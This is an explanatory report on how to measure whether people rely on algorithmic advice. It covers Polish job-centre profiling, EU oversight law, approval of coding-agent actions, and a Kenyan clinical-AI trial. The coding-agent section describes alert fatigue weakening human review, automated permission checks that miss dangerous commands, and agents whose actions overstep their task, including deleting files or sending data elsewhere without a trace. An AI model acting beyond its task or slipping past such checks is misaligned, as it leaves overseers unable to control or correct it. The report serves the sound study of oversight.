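Poland's system for profiling unemployed people is an example of a low override rate under pressure. Job centres used it from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. A clerk interviewed the applicant, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that the three profiles held 2%, 65% and 33% of people.

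Clerks could refuse the computer's result, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under one case in 100. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Some applicants tried to game the system instead. If an applicant got a different profile by adjusting her answers, the record would show a clerk accepting the result.

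No error rate is available for these profiles, and the earlier formula gives very different results depending on the rate assumed. If one profile in ten was wrong, clerks left at least nine-tenths of the mistakes uncorrected, but if fewer than one in 100 was wrong, they may have caught them all.

The authorities had reasons to want few overrides. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how policy-makers promoted the tool as objective, in contrast to the subjective judgement of frontline officials. Critics of the previous system had complained that it was opaque, left room for arbitrary decisions and led to different policies in different areas. AlgorithmWatch points out a contradiction between the labour ministry's wish for more standardised decisions and the tool's advisory role, which was supposed to give staff the final say. A low override rate could therefore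 be a sign both that standardisation was working and that human review was failing.

Requiring extra approval does not always stop people from overriding. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's permission to turn away "mandatory screen-in" calls, but they still turned away about a third of them. Lack of time and fear of repercussions may have deterred the Polish clerks more than the formal procedure did. An agency could test this by giving some offices more time per case, or a guarantee against penalties for reasoned overrides, and comparing their override rates with those of other offices.

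### Laws that rely on human review

Many governments treat the power to override as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, fourteen stress that staff have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An agency could try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "accept" on every output. European data-protection authorities said in 2018 that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's regulator said in 2020 that a rubber-stamped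 decision still falls under Article 22.

Both authorities look at whether reviewers have the competence and authority to depart from the output, and whether they consider all relevant information. According to Green, the authorities' guidance also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a good reason to investigate, but it would be a poor test by itself, because staff who carefully reviewed an accurate tool's outputs would also agree with it often. An agency could also pass such a test by telling staff to reject a few outputs at random.

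Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the systems, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article sets a target for how often people should override. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for many systems.

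Green's main objection to such rules is that they assume abilities people often lack. He cites evidence that people struggle to judge how good an algorithm's predictions are, that explanations can increase trust in wrong predictions, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In London, police using a live facial-recognition system judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Checking a prediction can also be harder than making one, especially if an agency bought the tool because it was more accurate than its staff.

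He also argues that these rules let agencies adopt bad tools and then blame the staff. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. Green replies that the chief and the vendors were more responsible, because they had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

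The law can end up relying on a tool having no effect. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool that never changes a decision cannot improve one. Arguing that it would have decided the same way without the tool may protect an agency in court, but it undermines the case for buying the tool.

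Keeping a human reviewer still has a good argument behind it. Green himself does not want governments to respond by letting algorithms decide alone. The workers in Allegheny County often made sensible decisions despite wrong scores, and some decisions depend on circumstances or values that no model includes. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the output can also improve the result. Requiring review seems worthwhile where the reviewer has useful information and the freedom to act on it.

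Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review and approval before they can start. He adds that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs many overrides. That goes too far where an agency has deliberately left some information out of the tool for staff to weigh, because overrides are then part of the design. But his demand for evidence is hard to object to, and an override rate would not provide that evidence. An agency could come closer by planting known errors in training cases and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

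### Approvals and interruptions with coding agents

People who supervise coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, may face dozens of approval requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them.

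Anthropic tested this by planting errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for confirmation won't make people behave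 safely, but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The same users are much less likely to approve the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, or they may find more to change. Either way, a single approval rate for the whole product would hide this difference.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they can manually approve fewer of its actions and still interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of sessions run without any manual approval rose from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent). Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced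 users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

On this account, users now make some overrides later, instead of at the permission request. An override rate based only on permission requests would miss these, along with every session in which the user had turned the requests off. But more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer supervision. Users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Claude, the agent's underlying model, classified these reasons itself. Experienced users may also take on different tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

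Repeated approval is also weak evidence of what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How much scrutiny practitioners applied depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat them as a stable preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

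Users also correct agents after the work is done. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, typically by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. A request to correct the finished work does not show that the user checked the commands the agent ran along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are also careful about the actions they approve. An agent could delete a file or send data elsewhere without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews.

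## How to measure reliance from override records

Measuring reliance requires an estimate of what users would have decided without the tool's output, which an override log does not record. A hospital can get this estimate by running the model on every case but showing its outputs for only a random subset.

1. Define which outputs count, with a rule that applies equally to shown and hidden outputs.
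2. Log when each output reached the user and what the user finally did.
3. Compare decisions with those of a randomised group whose outputs stayed hidden.
4. Repeat the comparison for each kind of case and, if there are enough data, for each user.
5. Have reviewers judge a sample of outputs, then check whether users overrode the wrong ones more often than the right ones.
6. Track these figures over time, along with changes to the tool, the staff and the patients.

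### What to count and what to log

Counting overrides by response or by visit can give very different results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, the tool in the later Kenyan trial, which the Nairobi clinic network Penda Health introduced in early 2025. The software sent the notes to the model each time a clinician finished typing in certain fields. The 20,589 visits with the tool produced 155,450 responses, or more than seven per visit. If a clinician ignored two alerts and fixed the problem after a third, a count by response would include two overrides, while a count by visit would include none.

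Software faults can also produce outputs that should be left out of the override rate. During testing at Penda, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the software checked the notes they were still writing, which could trigger another red alert. Counting these extra alerts would have made the override rate partly a measure of how often clinicians had unfinished notes.

The counting rule should depend only on what happens before the user responds. Counting only the alerts users opened would not work, because users cannot open hidden alerts, so the opened alerts would have no matching set of hidden cases. Counting the first output on each case is usually safer. Alarms from bedside monitors need a separate count because, as Xie and colleagues point out, they call for different responses from staff.

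For each output that counts, the log should record the model version, the recommendation, the times the software produced and displayed it, any acknowledgement, and the final decision with its time. Without these times, advice that arrived too late can look like an ordinary override. For example, some Penda clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, so a patient might already have gone to collect a drug when the clinician entered the prescription and got an alert about it.

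Without a record of whether a clinician saw an alert, it can be impossible to tell whether they overrode it. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, and red alerts did not always appear on the screen, so it is unclear whether the clinician decided against the advice or never saw it.

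### Comparing shown and hidden outputs

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers cannot observe a change of decision when the advice arrives with the case. Comparing two randomised groups avoids this problem because it does not require knowing anyone's first decision.

Suppose a hospital hides the outputs on a random half of its cases. Decisions match the output in 70% of cases where users saw it and in 62% of cases where they did not. Showing the outputs therefore raised agreement by 8 percentage points. Without the tool, 38% of decisions would have differed from its advice, so the share of disagreements that the tool changed is

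(70 − 62) / (100 − 62) = 8 / 38 ≈ 21%

An ordinary log would show only the 70%, which greatly overstates the tool's influence. The 21% estimates γ, Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the two sets of cases are alike. Random assignment should ensure this if there are enough cases. Comparing this year's decisions with last year's would also pick up any changes in staff, patients or guidelines.

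The comparison also assumes that the model works from the same kind of information in both groups. If clinicians who see alerts start writing fuller notes, the model will receive better inputs from them and may produce different outputs. Using only the first output on each case reduces this problem, but does not remove it if clinicians write differently from the start of a case.

The 21% is also correct only if seeing the advice never puts off someone who would have agreed with it, because the 8 points are a net change. If seeing the advice moved users away from it in 3% of cases, it must have moved them towards it in 11%, and it would have changed 11/38, or 29%, of disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* makes the same assumption, that people do not change their minds when the AI agrees with them. This is reasonable for most diagnoses but less so when the user dislikes the tool.

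Late or unseen outputs lower the average effect. If only 60% of the shown outputs reached users before they decided, and the others had no influence, the effect among those 60% was about 13 points. The 8-point estimate is still right for the tool as the hospital runs it. Removing late cases from only the shown group could bias the comparison, because the remaining cases might no longer resemble the hidden ones.

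Finally, the tool must not affect the hidden group indirectly. One Penda clinician thought better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without AI Consult. If people in the hidden group copy colleagues who have the tool, their decisions also move towards its advice, and the comparison understates the tool's influence.

Hiding outputs can also harm patients. In Penda's comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the model had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Nobody can know whether showing the alerts would have prevented the death. A hospital should hide outputs only while it is unsure whether they help, and should decide in advance what evidence would be enough to stop hiding them.

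*Beyond AI advice* tests a method in which a person and the AI decide each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, this was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. An organisation that worked this way would have an unaided first decision on every case, without hiding the AI's answer just for research, and could count disagreements directly. But it would learn nothing about how people respond to advice, because nobody would receive any.

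### Different cases and different users

An average effect can hide large differences between kinds of case. The table splits the invented example above into equal numbers of routine and unusual cases.

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when hidden | 80% | 44% | 62% |
| Agreement when shown | 82% | 58% | 70% |
| Disagreements that the tool changed | 10% | 25% | 21% |

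Users override the tool in 18% of routine cases and 42% of unusual ones, but it has much more influence on the unusual cases. A hospital that looked only at override rates might conclude that users reject the tool in the cases where it matters most.

Splitting the results by user is harder. If the hospital randomises cases, each user sees the tool's output for some cases and not for others, so the hospital can estimate the tool's effect on each user. But for a user with 50 cases of each kind, the 8-point estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, which is too wide to tell most users apart. If the hospital randomises users instead, each user sees the output for all cases or for none, so the hospital can't estimate individual effects and can compare only groups of users, such as junior and senior doctors.

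### Whether users can tell right outputs from wrong ones

A tool can change many decisions and still make them worse. The question for the fifth step is whether users are better at overriding wrong outputs than right ones, which can be measured as

discrimination = Pr[ override | output wrong ] − Pr[ override | output right ]

The two users compared earlier, who each overrode 300 of 1,000 outputs, would score 0 and about 56 percentage points. To estimate these scores, reviewers need to judge samples of both the followed and the overridden outputs, ideally without knowing what the user decided.

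Users can get a high score without judging the advice well. Suppose the tool in the example gives yes-or-no answers and is right 80% of the time.

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when hidden | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Agreement when shown | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| Disagreements that the tool changed | 27% | 11% | 21% |

Users who saw the outputs overrode 62% of the wrong ones and 22% of the right ones, a gap of 40 points. But the gap is the same for users who didn't see the outputs, because people who get 70% of cases right on their own will usually disagree with a wrong answer whether or not they see it. A better test includes only cases where users would have disagreed with the tool on their own. In those cases, they kept their own answer for 89% of the wrong outputs and 73% of the right ones, a gap of about 15 points.

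When people record a first decision, researchers can observe these cases directly. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, counts how often participants kept a correct answer when the AI's was wrong, and how often they ended up right after an initial disagreement. Across the datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, when the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, a gap of only 14 points. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, people lost more by rejecting its good advice than they gained by rejecting its bad advice.

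Signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from noise, separates this skill from a general willingness to take advice. Let *H* be the share of right advice that people follow and *F* the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [ *Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*) ]

*Z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *Z*(50%) is 0 and *Z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *d*′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong advice, and a positive *c* means they tend to reject advice, whether right or wrong. The averages of 34% and 20% give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so these people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and tended to reject both.

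The simple gap and *d*′ can rank users differently. Someone who follows 55% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice has a gap of ten points and a *d*′ of 0.25. Someone who follows 12% and 2% has the same gap but a *d*′ of 0.88, because a person who follows little advice has less room to show a gap. The gap is easier to explain to a hospital board, but *d*′ is better for comparing users who differ in how much advice they take. However, *d*′ relies on assumptions about the shape of people's uncertainty, and it is undefined if a user follows all or none of either the right advice or the wrong advice.

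A published *d*′ may measure how well people do the task with AI help rather than how well they catch the AI's mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants judged whether a theme was present, with different kinds of AI help, and *d*′ measured how well they detected the theme. A person could score well by copying an accurate AI, even with no ability to tell when it was wrong.

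How often users agree with a tool overall doesn't show whether they can tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) show this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* with a tool that gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a user who follows seven. Depending on which seven the user follows, between four and ten of the final decisions are correct.

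| Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Correct decisions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 10 | 100 points |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 52 points |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 points |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −43 points |

Agreement is 70% in every row, but accuracy ranges from 40% to 100%. A user who followed seven recommendations at random would average 58% accuracy. Agreement does limit how accurate users can be. If a tool is right 90% of the time and users follow less than 80% of its outputs, they must be less accurate than the tool alone, even if they override every wrong one.

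Final accuracy is not a substitute either, as two experiments reanalysed by Schoeffer and colleagues show. In one, by Liu and colleagues, participants who saw static explanations followed 85.9% of a tool's outputs and made 61.5% of decisions correctly, fewer than the 67% the tool would have got right alone. They overrode about 13% of its wrong outputs and 15% of its right ones, so they could not tell them apart. In the other, participants without explanations followed 59.6% of outputs and made 59.5% of decisions correctly, more than the 57% their tool would have got right alone. They overrode about half of the wrong outputs and a third of the right ones. Their final accuracy was slightly lower than the first group's only because their tool was worse.

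Random mistakes by reviewers make discrimination look smaller than it is. At Penda, two physicians who rated the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22). If half of a tool's outputs are wrong and reviewers mislabel 20% of outputs at random, a true gap of 50 points would appear as 30. But if reviewers tend to miss the same errors as users, the gap could look larger than it is.

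### The Penda Health rollout

Penda's records cover most of these steps and show how much reliance can change within a few weeks. In 2024, Penda offered an earlier version of AI Consult that gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The new version ran automatically, with the same green, yellow and red signals as the later trial. A red alert was a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before changing or keeping the decision.

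From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not.

Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the model's last check of at least one part of the notes still produced a red alert. If a clinician dealt with the problem, the next check would probably come back yellow or green. The model also checked the comparison group's notes, so Penda could calculate how many of those visits would have ended with an unresolved alert.

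At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert. The rates were almost the same even though clinicians in the comparison group saw no alerts, so the tool was having very little effect. From overrides alone, Penda might have concluded that clinicians were responding to most red alerts, since over 60% of visits ended without one.

Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so they looked for other reasons for the overrides. They watched clinicians at work and found that the model responded slowly because so many people were using the software at once. They rewrote the code, which brought the average wait to under three seconds. They also changed the model's instructions so that it would stop recommending tests the clinics did not have. Some clinicians wrote their notes late, so Penda coached them to enter information while the patient was still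 with them.

In March, Penda began a more active campaign. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others every week, and training sessions used real cases where an alert had improved care. Managers sent clinicians their own unresolved-alert rates and told them which tenth they ranked in among their peers. Many clinicians were surprised by how they compared.

The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Calculated the same way as the 21% above, the tool and the campaign together removed about half of the unresolved alerts. Only the comparison group could rule out a general improvement in the clinics' notes, although a before-and-after comparison would have given a similar answer here.

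Some of that fall came from clinicians making fewer mistakes. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the notes produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% without it. Clinicians had apparently learned what would set off an alert. An override log could not capture this influence because it records only how clinicians respond to alerts that appear.

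Clinicians with the tool varied in how they responded. The rate fell from 20% to zero at the 10th percentile, near the most responsive end, and also improved at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. But at the 90th percentile it worsened again towards the end of the campaign. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged, but they might also have had more unusual patients, received more wrong alerts or resented the ranking. Percentiles describe positions in a distribution, so the clinicians at the 90th percentile in April may not be the same people as in February.

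To see whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often errors occurred with the tool than without it.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests and investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
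| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reduction in treatment errors was not statistically significant in the first month (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%). In the second period it was significant (6.8% to 18.3%), at about seven fewer visits with a treatment error per hundred. Korom and colleagues treat the change between periods as evidence that the campaign worked. But a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that the difference between the reductions was just short of statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.07), and errors in ordering tests did not follow the same pattern. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts at around the same time, so the figures cannot separate the effects of coaching, ranking and a better tool.

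### Better care or better notes

In Penda's measure, the same model produced the alerts and determined whether they counted as resolved, a weakness that any hospital copying the measure would share. A clinician could clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence that led the model to mark the alert resolved, and the measure would improve equally either way. When managers rank people on a figure, those people have a reason to improve the figure itself, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

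The measure seems to have had some connection to errors in care. The physicians who rated the visits found treatment errors in 68% of those where the model's last check of the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The pattern for diagnosis was similar. But for tests and investigations, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so an unresolved alert there seems to have had very little to do with errors.

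The physicians based these ratings on the clinicians' notes and never saw the patients, so the ratings could improve just because clinicians wrote more down. For example, a clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now began recording the answers would appear to have improved. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, which are also the easiest to fix by writing more.

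The reduction in treatment errors was larger when language models rated the visits (21.5% with GPT-4.1 and 19.1% with o3, another OpenAI model) than when physicians did (12.7%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law may explain this, since clinicians had been writing notes for a similar model to check. OpenAI funded the study, made the model behind AI Consult and employed several of the authors.

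Some evidence is harder to explain by note-taking alone. Physicians found fewer wrong medications among visits with the tool, and prescriptions are part of the treatment as well as the record. The median time with the clinician was also longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, although some of that was probably spent typing. Patients' own reports were inconclusive. In follow-up calls, which only about 38% of patients answered, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

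Ranking clinicians can also discourage justified overrides. One clinician complained about red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Leaving those alerts unresolved was good practice but would have counted against the clinician in the ranking. Free-text reasons might have helped managers distinguish such cases from unjustified overrides.

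A hospital could reduce these problems by checking at least one outcome that clinicians cannot change just by making an entry in the record, such as which drugs the pharmacy dispensed or whether a referred patient saw the specialist. Before ranking clinicians, it could also have physicians review some unresolved alerts and exclude the alerts where the clinician was right.

### Small samples and clustered cases

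An 8-point difference can easily arise by chance when there are few cases. With 1,000 shown and 1,000 hidden cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 12 points. With 200 of each, it would run from about −1 to 17 points, so the hospital could not be confident that the tool had any effect.

Chance can also make users look skilled. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how often people who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones would still beat the tool by luck. This happens 18% of the time if the tool is right on seven of ten cases and the user follows seven outputs, and about 31% of the time if the tool is right on 60 of 100 cases and the user follows 95. A user who almost always follows the tool makes only a few overrides, so most of them can easily be right by chance.

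These figures treat every case as separate, but cases from the same user tend to resemble one another. If a hospital randomises users, the number of users matters more than the number of cases. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of cases per user and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same user. Suppose that each group's 1,000 cases come from 20 users with 50 cases each, and ρ is 0.05. The variance is then about 3.5 times as large, and the interval widens from 4–12 points to roughly 0–16. Collecting more cases from the same 20 users would help much less than recruiting more users.

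Penda's clinicians each contributed around 400 visits, so clustering by clinician could have greatly affected the results. When Korom and colleagues adjusted for clustering and for differences between clinics and patients, the reduction in treatment errors barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.2%. The reduction in history-taking errors fell from 31.8% to 25.3% but remained significant.

### Changes in cases and users over time

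Overall agreement can change even if users treat each kind of case as before. Suppose they follow 90% of outputs on simple cases and 50% on difficult ones. If the share of difficult cases rises from 20% to 50%, overall agreement falls from 82% to 70%. This might happen when a hospital opens a trauma unit or when a new model version raises more alerts about complicated patients. Analysts can avoid this by calculating agreement separately for each kind of case, then combining the results using the same mix every month. A shadow-mode group that runs throughout the period also helps, since a change in patients should affect both groups.

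Learning can also change the mix of alerts. Suppose clinicians get 100 alerts a week and override 40. After some months, they have learned to avoid the mistakes they agree are mistakes, so they get only 50 alerts and override 35 of them. The override rate has risen from 40% to 70%, even though the tool now influences their work more. Reporting alerts per hundred patients alongside the override rate would show the drop in alerts.

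A more basic difficulty is that what users see on one case affects how they treat the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that this breaks a standard assumption of randomised trials, that the treatment of one case has no effect on another. In their models, users may pay more attention to a tool they see often, respond less as high-risk warnings accumulate, or lose trust as they see more errors.

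The size of the measured effect then depends on whether the hospital randomises cases or users. In the first of these models, the probability that a judge follows advice she would otherwise have rejected is

*J* = *b* + *a* × (share of past cases with advice)

In this example, *b* is 0.2, *a* is 0.4, and the tool recommends detention in 30 percentage points more cases than judges would choose by themselves. If every judge sees advice on half of her cases, *J* is 0.4 and the advice raises the detention rate by 0.4 × 30 = 12 points on the cases where she sees it. If half of the judges see advice on every case and the others see none, *J* is 0.6 for the judges who see it, and the advice raises their detention rate by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. The court should expect the 18-point increase if it gives the tool to everyone.

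Randomising cases can also overstate the effect of full use. In the model where warnings pile up, *J* falls as the share of past cases with a high-risk warning rises. With *b* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4 and a tool that rates half of all defendants as high risk, randomising cases again gives an effect of 12 points, but randomising judges gives only 9. A court that randomised cases and found a 12-point effect could not tell from that result alone whether full use of the tool would have a larger or smaller effect.

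Raji and Liu applied their models to data from the Dane County bail trial, which involved only one judge, and simulated how several judges would have decided under different ways of assigning the scores. The estimated effect on decisions varied by a factor of up to ten for non-white women but hardly varied for white men. The models determined how the simulated judges behaved, so the results show how large the problem could be, not how large it was. Imai and colleagues had tested whether one case affected another and found no effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected this kind of adaptation, because it shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with scores at one half.

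Randomising users avoids much of this, and Agweyu and colleagues chose it for the later Kenyan trial because clinicians could not realistically switch back and forth between working with and without the tool. However, it gives a wider margin of error and no estimate for individual users. A hospital with enough users can combine the two methods by randomly assigning some users to see no outputs, some to see half and some to see all of them. Comparing the half and full groups on cases where outputs appear then directly measures how much users adapt to seeing the tool more often.

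## What the reasons for overrides reveal, and whether to retrain on them

A hospital can measure how often a tool changes decisions by comparing shown and hidden outputs, but this doesn't explain why users reject the rest of its advice. The most direct evidence is the reasons users select or type when they override the tool. Most systems offer a list of set reasons, a free-text box, or both.

In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected the lists of preset override reasons from ten US healthcare organisations. The lists ranged from three to 100 options. In 2016, users at these organisations saw 3.1 million drug interaction warnings and overrode 91% of them. Two organisations required a reason for every override. At the other eight, users gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

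Hospitals collect override reasons to improve alerts, but also to show in a lawsuit that the prescriber knew about the risk, to save the pharmacist a phone call, or to make the prescriber think twice. "Will monitor" works well as legal evidence and as an explanation for the pharmacist, but it doesn't indicate whether the alert was worth showing. It belonged to the most common category in the study, although only five of the ten sites offered a similar option. One site supplied two-thirds of all the reasons, so the overall ranking depends heavily on which options that site listed.

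Seven sites offered override reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one list for every kind of drug alert. Users chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, about 4% of all the reasons they gave. Wright and colleagues suspect that users facing a long list pick the top item or a random one to get on with the order. If so, the share of careless answers is probably above 4%, because a plausible reason picked at random looks the same as one chosen carefully.

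Picking the quickest override reason makes sense for users, who gain almost nothing from giving an accurate one. In the two Saudi hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues audited, doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that there was an override. They typed something in 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

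Many override reasons are promises to act later. In the kidney-disease trial that Samal and colleagues analysed, 89% of overrides came with a reason such as "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". The only option on the list for a doctor who thought the advice was wrong was "other", so disagreement appeared only in the 98 typed comments. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, found that prescribers gave "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 43.9% of 496 overrides. Among the overrides with this reason that reviewers considered appropriate, prescribers did the monitoring in only 35.5%.

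### Finding broken alerts from angry comments

Free text can be more useful than preset reasons if someone reads it. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides noticed by chance that some comments were furious, and the complaints turned out to be justified. One user wrote "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" about a reminder to check blood levels of that drug, an immunosuppressant. The rule did not distinguish cyclosporine taken by mouth from cyclosporine eye drops, which need no blood test.

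In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then searched for such faults systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them had ten or more comments, 36,369 in total. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and checked the complaints against the patient's chart and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it shouldn't have. It counted as improvable if it had fired in line with its logic but without taking important information in the chart into account.

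The reviewer examined 120 of the 282 rules that fired and found 62 broken, 13 improvable and 45 with no fault. The published figure of malfunctions in 26% of all active rules is the 75 broken or improvable rules divided by all 282. The broken rules alone were 22% of the 282 and just over half of the 120 examined. Nobody checked the other 162, so the true share could be higher. A single misfire was enough for a rule to count as broken, so the 26% is not the share of alerts that were wrong.

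Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules to put the faulty ones first:

- the number of comments per alert shown
- the share of comments containing words or punctuation from a hand-made list of signs of annoyance
- the share that a simple statistical classifier, trained on ten labelled comments per rule, flagged as worth investigating

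| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.487 |
| List of "cranky" words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 |
| Random order (expected) | about 12 | 0.5 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Over the whole list, ranking the rules by counting comments was no better than ordering them at random, and near the top it was worse. A likely reason is that clinicians also use the comment box to explain a sensible exception or supply information the alert asked for. A sound rule whose overrides need explaining can therefore get more comments per alert than a broken rule whose alerts users simply close.

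The word list did almost as well as the classifier with much less work. Both results may slightly overstate how well the methods work, because an angry comment also made the reviewer more likely to investigate the rule. The hospital still had staff read the comments. These averaged only 25 characters, so staff could look through all of them every day, with the cranky ones highlighted.

### From complaint to repair

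*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how this daily reading worked at two large health systems, Mass General Brigham (the new name of Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Users left 623,270 override comments, on 1.3% of the alerts shown. The paper gives the period as 30 months, but its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. Users could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on any alert and add a comment, which went straight to the team. They left only 2,639 comments this way.

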